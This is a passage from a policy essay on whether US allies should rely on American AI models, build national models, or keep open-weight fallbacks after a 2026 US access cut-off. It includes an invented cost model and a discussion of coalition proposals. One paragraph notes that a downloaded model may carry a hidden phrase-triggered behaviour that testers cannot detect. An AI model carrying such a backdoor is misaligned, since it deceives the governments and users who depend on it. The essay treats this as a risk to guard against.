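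A national model would probably also lag behind the frontier, which matters most in cyber defence. Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview within a year, so if an ally's own model had been a year behind, some attackers would have had comparable models before the ally's defenders did.

Building its own model would not end the ally's dependence on the United States either. The ally would still need advanced chips, most of them American designs, and the US government can restrict those too. Belfield points out that such chips are hard to stockpile because each generation goes out of date quickly. A halt to chip exports would take effect more slowly than a loss of access, though, because the ally's data centre could keep running on the chips it has, while a hosted account would stop working the same day.

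### What dependence costs

A ministry that adopts one company's model gradually builds its work around it. Programmers write software that depends on that model's output, staff learn how it behaves, and the people who used to do the work by hand retire or move on. The provider can then raise its prices, and losing access does much more harm in the fifth year than in the first. Britain already depends heavily on American suppliers. UKTN's *The UK’s AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) reports that large American technology companies hold an estimated £8 billion of government contracts.

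*Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, identifies two risks besides a cut-off: the economic gains from AI could flow overseas, and Britain could lose the ability to regulate the technology on its own terms. On regulation, the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, notes that a government cannot properly check whether a model treats welfare claimants or hospital patients fairly if it cannot see the model's weights, training data or decision logic. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but hospitals and councils use hundreds of other AI systems, and auditors can examine those only if the vendor agrees.

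Dependence in one field can also expose an ally to pressure in another. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to retake the Suez Canal. The pound was under strain, and the United States blocked emergency support from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain's need for dollars was unrelated to the canal, but it gave Washington a quick way to end the operation. An ally that runs its tax office on an American model could face similar pressure over tariffs or over fines on American companies. There is no public evidence that the United States has used access to AI models this way against an ally, but it did use access to intelligence to press Ukraine over peace talks.

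The loss of skills may be the hardest consequence to reverse. People learn to train large models by training them, and they move to where that work is. Daws (2026) reports in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* that Britain's official science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, warned the country could become a "high-value AI customer". A country with no experienced engineers also finds it harder to judge what it is buying.

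Britain had a similar experience with nuclear weapons. In 1943 it agreed to pool its atomic research with the United States. Belfield describes Britain and Canada as mainly handing over research and some scientists to an American project, with no part in the decisions. Congress ended the sharing by law in 1946. Britain then built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 the United States signed an agreement to resume nuclear cooperation. Britain's success probably helped persuade the Americans, as did the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. The case suggests that an ally with its own programme gets better terms. But an AI model goes out of date much faster than a bomb design, which stays useful for decades.

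### How control of a hub becomes leverage

"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), an article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes the general mechanism. Farrell and Newman observed that payments and data flow mostly through a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the network that others already use. This concentrates power in global networks, which economists had often expected to spread it because everyone in them depends on everyone else. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

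Their clearest case is Swift, the Belgium-based payments network. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained Swift's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, American and European pressure led Swift to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

To exploit a hub, a state needs control of it and also laws and institutions that let it give the hub's operators orders. Farrell and Newman thought the United States was well placed to watch internet traffic but poorly placed to cut countries off from it, because it lacked the necessary laws and institutions. Hosted AI models already allowed monitoring through usage logs, and the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 was an attempt to cut off access. If a court rules that remote use of a model is not an export, Washington will lose its most convenient legal tool for doing so, though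 Congress could replace it.

The usual reply is that a government weakens a hub by using it as a weapon. Jacob Lew, then the American treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that too many sanctions could drive business away from the dollar and from American banks. The record since then suggests that leaving is hard. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX so that European firms could trade with Iran without using dollars. But the firms were afraid of losing the American market, and INSTEX completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

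The reply is stronger for AI models than for payments. A payment network is useless with only one member, so nobody wants to leave first, but a model works just as well for a country that is alone in using it. An ally can also download a decent model in an afternoon. Users stay with the best American models mostly because of their quality. An ally loses that quality if it leaves, but the quality doesn't depend on how many other countries stay. Chips are a much tighter chokepoint than models because they have to be made in factories and can't be downloaded.

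### An invented example

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The following ones are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars or anything else.

Suppose that access to American models is worth 100 a year to an ally, and that Washington withdraws it in any given year with probability q. If it does, the ally loses the 100 and suffers another 200 in damage as services fail. The expected value of access is therefore 100(1 − q) − 200q, or 100 − 300q. A national model is less capable and yields only 50 a year, at a cost of 30, which leaves 20. Access is the better choice when 100 − 300q is greater than 20, which is when q is below about 0.27.

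The ally could also keep a fallback, such as an open-weight model on its own computers. If the fallback costs 10 a year and reduces a withdrawal's damage from 200 to 80, access with a fallback is worth 100(1 − q) − 80q − 10, or 90 − 180q. This is better than plain access when q is above about 0.08, and better than the national model when q is below about 0.39.

| Yearly chance of withdrawal | Access alone | Access with a fallback | National model |
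|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 | 81 | 20 |
| 10% | 70 | 72 | 20 |
| 20% | 40 | 54 | 20 |
| 30% | 10 | 36 | 20 |
| 40% | −20 | 18 | 20 |

On these numbers, building its own model becomes an ally's best option only if it expects a withdrawal of access in about two years out of five. The fallback is worthwhile at a much lower rate, about one year in twelve.

The fallback also reduces the pressure Washington can apply. An ally with access alone goes from 100 to −200 if it loses access, so it could rationally concede up to 300 to keep it. With a fallback, the ally drops from 90 to −90, so it should concede at most 180. Washington's threat can work even if it never withdraws access. If an ally always gave in, there would be no withdrawals on record, and an observer would wrongly conclude that q was zero and access was safe.

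The example treats every withdrawal as lasting a year, but the June controls lasted 18 days. If losses built up evenly over time, an 18-day withdrawal would mean a loss of about 15 of the 300, and an ally could go through one every year and still do far better than with a national model. That estimate of the loss is too low for a hospital or a power grid, where most of the harm would come in the first few days, before people had found substitutes.

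The chance of withdrawal also depends on the ally's policies, and it is probably highest in a crisis, when the model is worth most. The damage from withdrawal would grow as the ally came to rely more on the model. The 50 does not include some benefits of a national programme, which would train engineers, support other companies and perhaps make Washington less inclined to cut access. A national model that needed American chips would also have a withdrawal risk.

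### What allies have done since June 2026

Most governments have not committed to either access or building alone. Britain is the best documented case. In July, the month after the cut-off, the Council for Science and Technology advised the government to write a plan for AI sovereignty. The council recommended trusted access to leading models as well as investment in skills and data, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). The government published the advice on 19 October. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the cost of the resulting policy at £1.1 billion.

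Some of the British effort predates the cut-off. According to UKTN, a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund launched in April 2026. UKTN also mentions a further £2 billion to upgrade the country's AI and quantum capabilities. These sums may overlap with the £1.1 billion. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 8 June, four days before the Commerce Department's letter, the British company Cosine announced that it would build a model called Lumen Sovereign with BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and others. They plan to train it on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol.

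Lumen Sovereign's backers call it a frontier model, which looks optimistic. Isambard-AI opened in 2025 with about 5,400 advanced chips, all from Nvidia. That was roughly a twentieth of the number xAI had in Memphis a year earlier. Lumen Sovereign could still be very useful to a British bank or shipyard that wants to keep its data at home, but it is unlikely to find the flaws that a model like Mythos finds.

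The first contracts under Britain's procurement scheme for AI research were much smaller. The scheme's budget was £100 million when its first competitions opened (Telecompaper's *UK govt launches Sovereign AI R&D Procurement competitions*) and £180 million by December (Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026)). Companies keep the rights to what they develop. On 2 December Narayan announced the first two winners (Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026)). Arondite received £3.1 million for AI that can adapt to front-line conditions, and Doubleword received £2 million for an 18-month project to make models cheaper to run on British infrastructure (EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026)). A second round was due to open on 7 December. In November the government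 also invested in Fractile, a British AI chip designer (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)).

Even the £1.1 billion is only about 0.3 per cent of the $500 billion Leicht estimated for a joint frontier effort by allied democracies. So Britain is not trying to replace American models, despite the word "sovereign". Its spending makes more sense as a way to keep some skills and prepare a fallback. Doubleword's project fits this purpose well, because a fallback is only useful if the country can afford to run it.

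The European Union had also started before the cut-off of June 2026. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. RUSI reported in June 2026 that the Commission had just presented a package on technological sovereignty, with an open-source strategy and a proposed law to expand Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure. Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024, and South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build national models. The cut-off strengthened the case for these programmes.

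A joint model would spread the cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a plan for several countries to develop advanced AI together. Twenty-nine researchers and policy experts wrote it, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Maximator is an encouraging precedent, because five European states used it to share the cost of signals intelligence for decades. But a frontier model costs far more than a satellite dish, and the partners would have to agree on where to put the data centre and whose companies could use the result.

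Open-weight models are the cheapest fallback. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that is the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Singapore uses this Chinese technology even though it is on an American list of trusted partners as a founding signatory of Pax Silica. Chile's president presented Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026. RUSI expects countries that take this route to invest in skills, national language models and the protection of their own data.

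A country that downloads a Chinese model still relies on its developer to publish the next version. The developer may also have trained the model to avoid certain topics or to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase, and testers cannot reliably rule this out. A government can reduce the risk by keeping the model off the internet and away from secret files. The remaining risk is acceptable if the model is a fallback for drafting letters, but less acceptable if it is a fallback for defending a power grid.

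A downloaded model can serve as a fallback only if the ally has enough chips to run it for essential services, software that works with either model, and records stored outside the American provider's systems. The ally also has to switch a department over to it every few months to check that everything works.

### Terms that would make access more dependable

An ally that accepts access could bargain for better terms, the most modest of which is advance notice. A developer could promise 90 days' warning before it closes an account, but that promise would not bind the Commerce Department, and an American court is unlikely to make a company break the law to honour a contract with a foreign ministry. The US government would therefore have to give the guarantee itself. It would surely insist on an exception for emergencies, and would have treated June as one.

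A compromise might let Washington suspend access immediately but make the suspension lapse after, say, 14 days unless officials gave the ally written reasons. In June, this rule would have shortened the interruption by only a few days, but the allies would have learned what the problem was and could have offered to help fix it.

Companies can promise to resist orders to suspend service. RUSI notes that after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs in April 2025, Microsoft pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a pledge gives a government some reason to hesitate, but it doesn't keep the service running during the lawsuit.

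Microsoft also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, where European partners could use them if the company had to stop providing its services. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds an asset and releases it only if certain events occur. For an AI model, a custodian would hold the encrypted weights in a data centre on the ally's territory. The designers could split the key among the developer, the custodian and the ally, so that any two could unlock the model. The ally could not use the weights early unless the developer or the custodian agreed, but after a cut-off it could unlock them with the custodian even if Washington forbade the developer to help.

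Escrow solves the ally's problem, but Washington may refuse what it requires. Moving the weights is plainly an export, though remote use may not be, so the United States would have to license the transfer in advance and agree not to revoke the licence later. The developer would have to deposit each new version, the ally would have to keep idle chips ready, and the custodian could not be an American company. The data centre would also need the same protection against theft as one in daily use.

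Legal exemptions have a better record. Canada has long been partly exempt from American licensing requirements for defence exports. In 2024, as part of the AUKUS defence partnership, the State Department added an exemption for Britain and Australia after judging their export controls comparable to its own. It covers approved users in those countries and excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies. New Zealand has no such exemption, so this group, too, is smaller than the Five Eyes.

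A similar exemption could have kept British and Australian institutions connected in June 2026, but only if Congress had written it to override letters to individual companies. An exemption that rests on a department's rule is easier to lose. The State Department cut back Canada's exemption in 1999, over fears that goods were reaching other countries, and restored much of it two years later. The exemptions in the 2025 chip rule never took full effect.

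An ally could also seek terms that would leave it better off even if access ended. ai@cam's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from a Cambridge University programme, recommends that Britain demand knowledge transfer and joint development from its partners, not only use of their current products. British engineers who had worked on an American model would keep that experience after a cut-off. It is one of the few benefits that Washington could not take back, so American companies may resist providing it.

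### A share in decisions, and what outsiders would get

The most ambitious term an ally could seek is a say in how the United States develops and shares its models. Belfield's proposed US-led partnership goes furthest toward this. Governments and companies would share the costs, as in the F-35 fighter program, which partner countries joined in three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid and determined how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for, and how early it got the aircraft.

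Allies would have less influence than "partnership" suggests. Belfield considers consensus, majority votes, and votes weighted by contribution, but expects the United States to reject all three because they risk deadlock or let it be outvoted. More likely, the United States would consult its allies and then decide. The computers would also be on American soil, under American guard. Allies could still object or leave, and because their money and resources would matter, the United States would have to keep most of them reasonably content.

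The partners would get either accounts on the central system or a copy of the model's weights. If they got the weights, licensed companies or agencies in each country would hold the model, adapt it and offer it to local users, and inspectors would check that nobody copied it or trained it to do something dangerous. Few other proposals would give allies weights in an organised way.

Belfield argues that allies could bargain for access because they have an alternative. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology with British and Canadian researchers and French, Canadian and Scandinavian electricity. But Belfield doubts that the threat to build their own models is fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. The F-35 programme gives another reason for caution, because the United States expelled Turkey from it in 2019 for buying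 a Russian air defence system, even though Turkey had invested more than $1 billion and made hundreds of parts for the aircraft.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a tougher plan in June 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the American government will take charge of the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028, as they approach superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. A coalition of democracies would pool its best scientists and chips, and the new data centres, worth trillions of dollars, would be in the United States. He modelled the close coalition on the 1943 atomic agreement between Britain and America, which barred either country from using the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. That would be a much stronger right than consultation, but Congress ended the arrangement in 1946.

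Both authors leave most of the world outside the inner group, and they offer it different things.

| | Belfield | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| Inner group | The United States, allied democracies and companies | The United States and a coalition of democracies |
| Who decides | Washington, after consulting partners | Washington leads; the allies' rights are mostly undefined |
| What outsiders get | Advanced chips, if they meet safety rules | Peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference |
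| What outsiders accept | Inspections and rules on large training runs | No superintelligence of their own, and safety rules |

Belfield would let states outside the partnership import advanced chips once an international agency had confirmed that they regulated AI properly. A country such as the United Arab Emirates could then develop models of its own. But if the partnership succeeds, it would get the newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively, while older ones would pass to licensed bodies in the participating states. Belfield leaves the question of sharing the models' benefits with poorer countries to further research, mentioning moral arguments and possible deals in a footnote.

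Aschenbrenner offers outsiders a clearer bargain, modelled on the US offer of help with nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, he extends it even to China, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. Its weakness is that he also expects the leader in superintelligence to have a decisive military advantage over everyone else. A country in that position could stop sharing the benefits, or start interfering, and no one could hold it to its word.

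Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have not done well so far. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 the laboratories had not merged and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, although some of the deadlines run to 2028. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, rejects the assumption that superintelligence must make one country untouchable. It recommends sharing the benefits of the most capable systems and even some power over them.

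For a country choosing today, the main difference from Five Eyes is that members of Aschenbrenner's wider ring would promise not to build the most powerful systems. The UKUSA agreement required no comparable promise about signals intelligence. A state that kept the promise for ten years would have few people left who could build such a system, so it would have little to fall back on if the benefits stopped.
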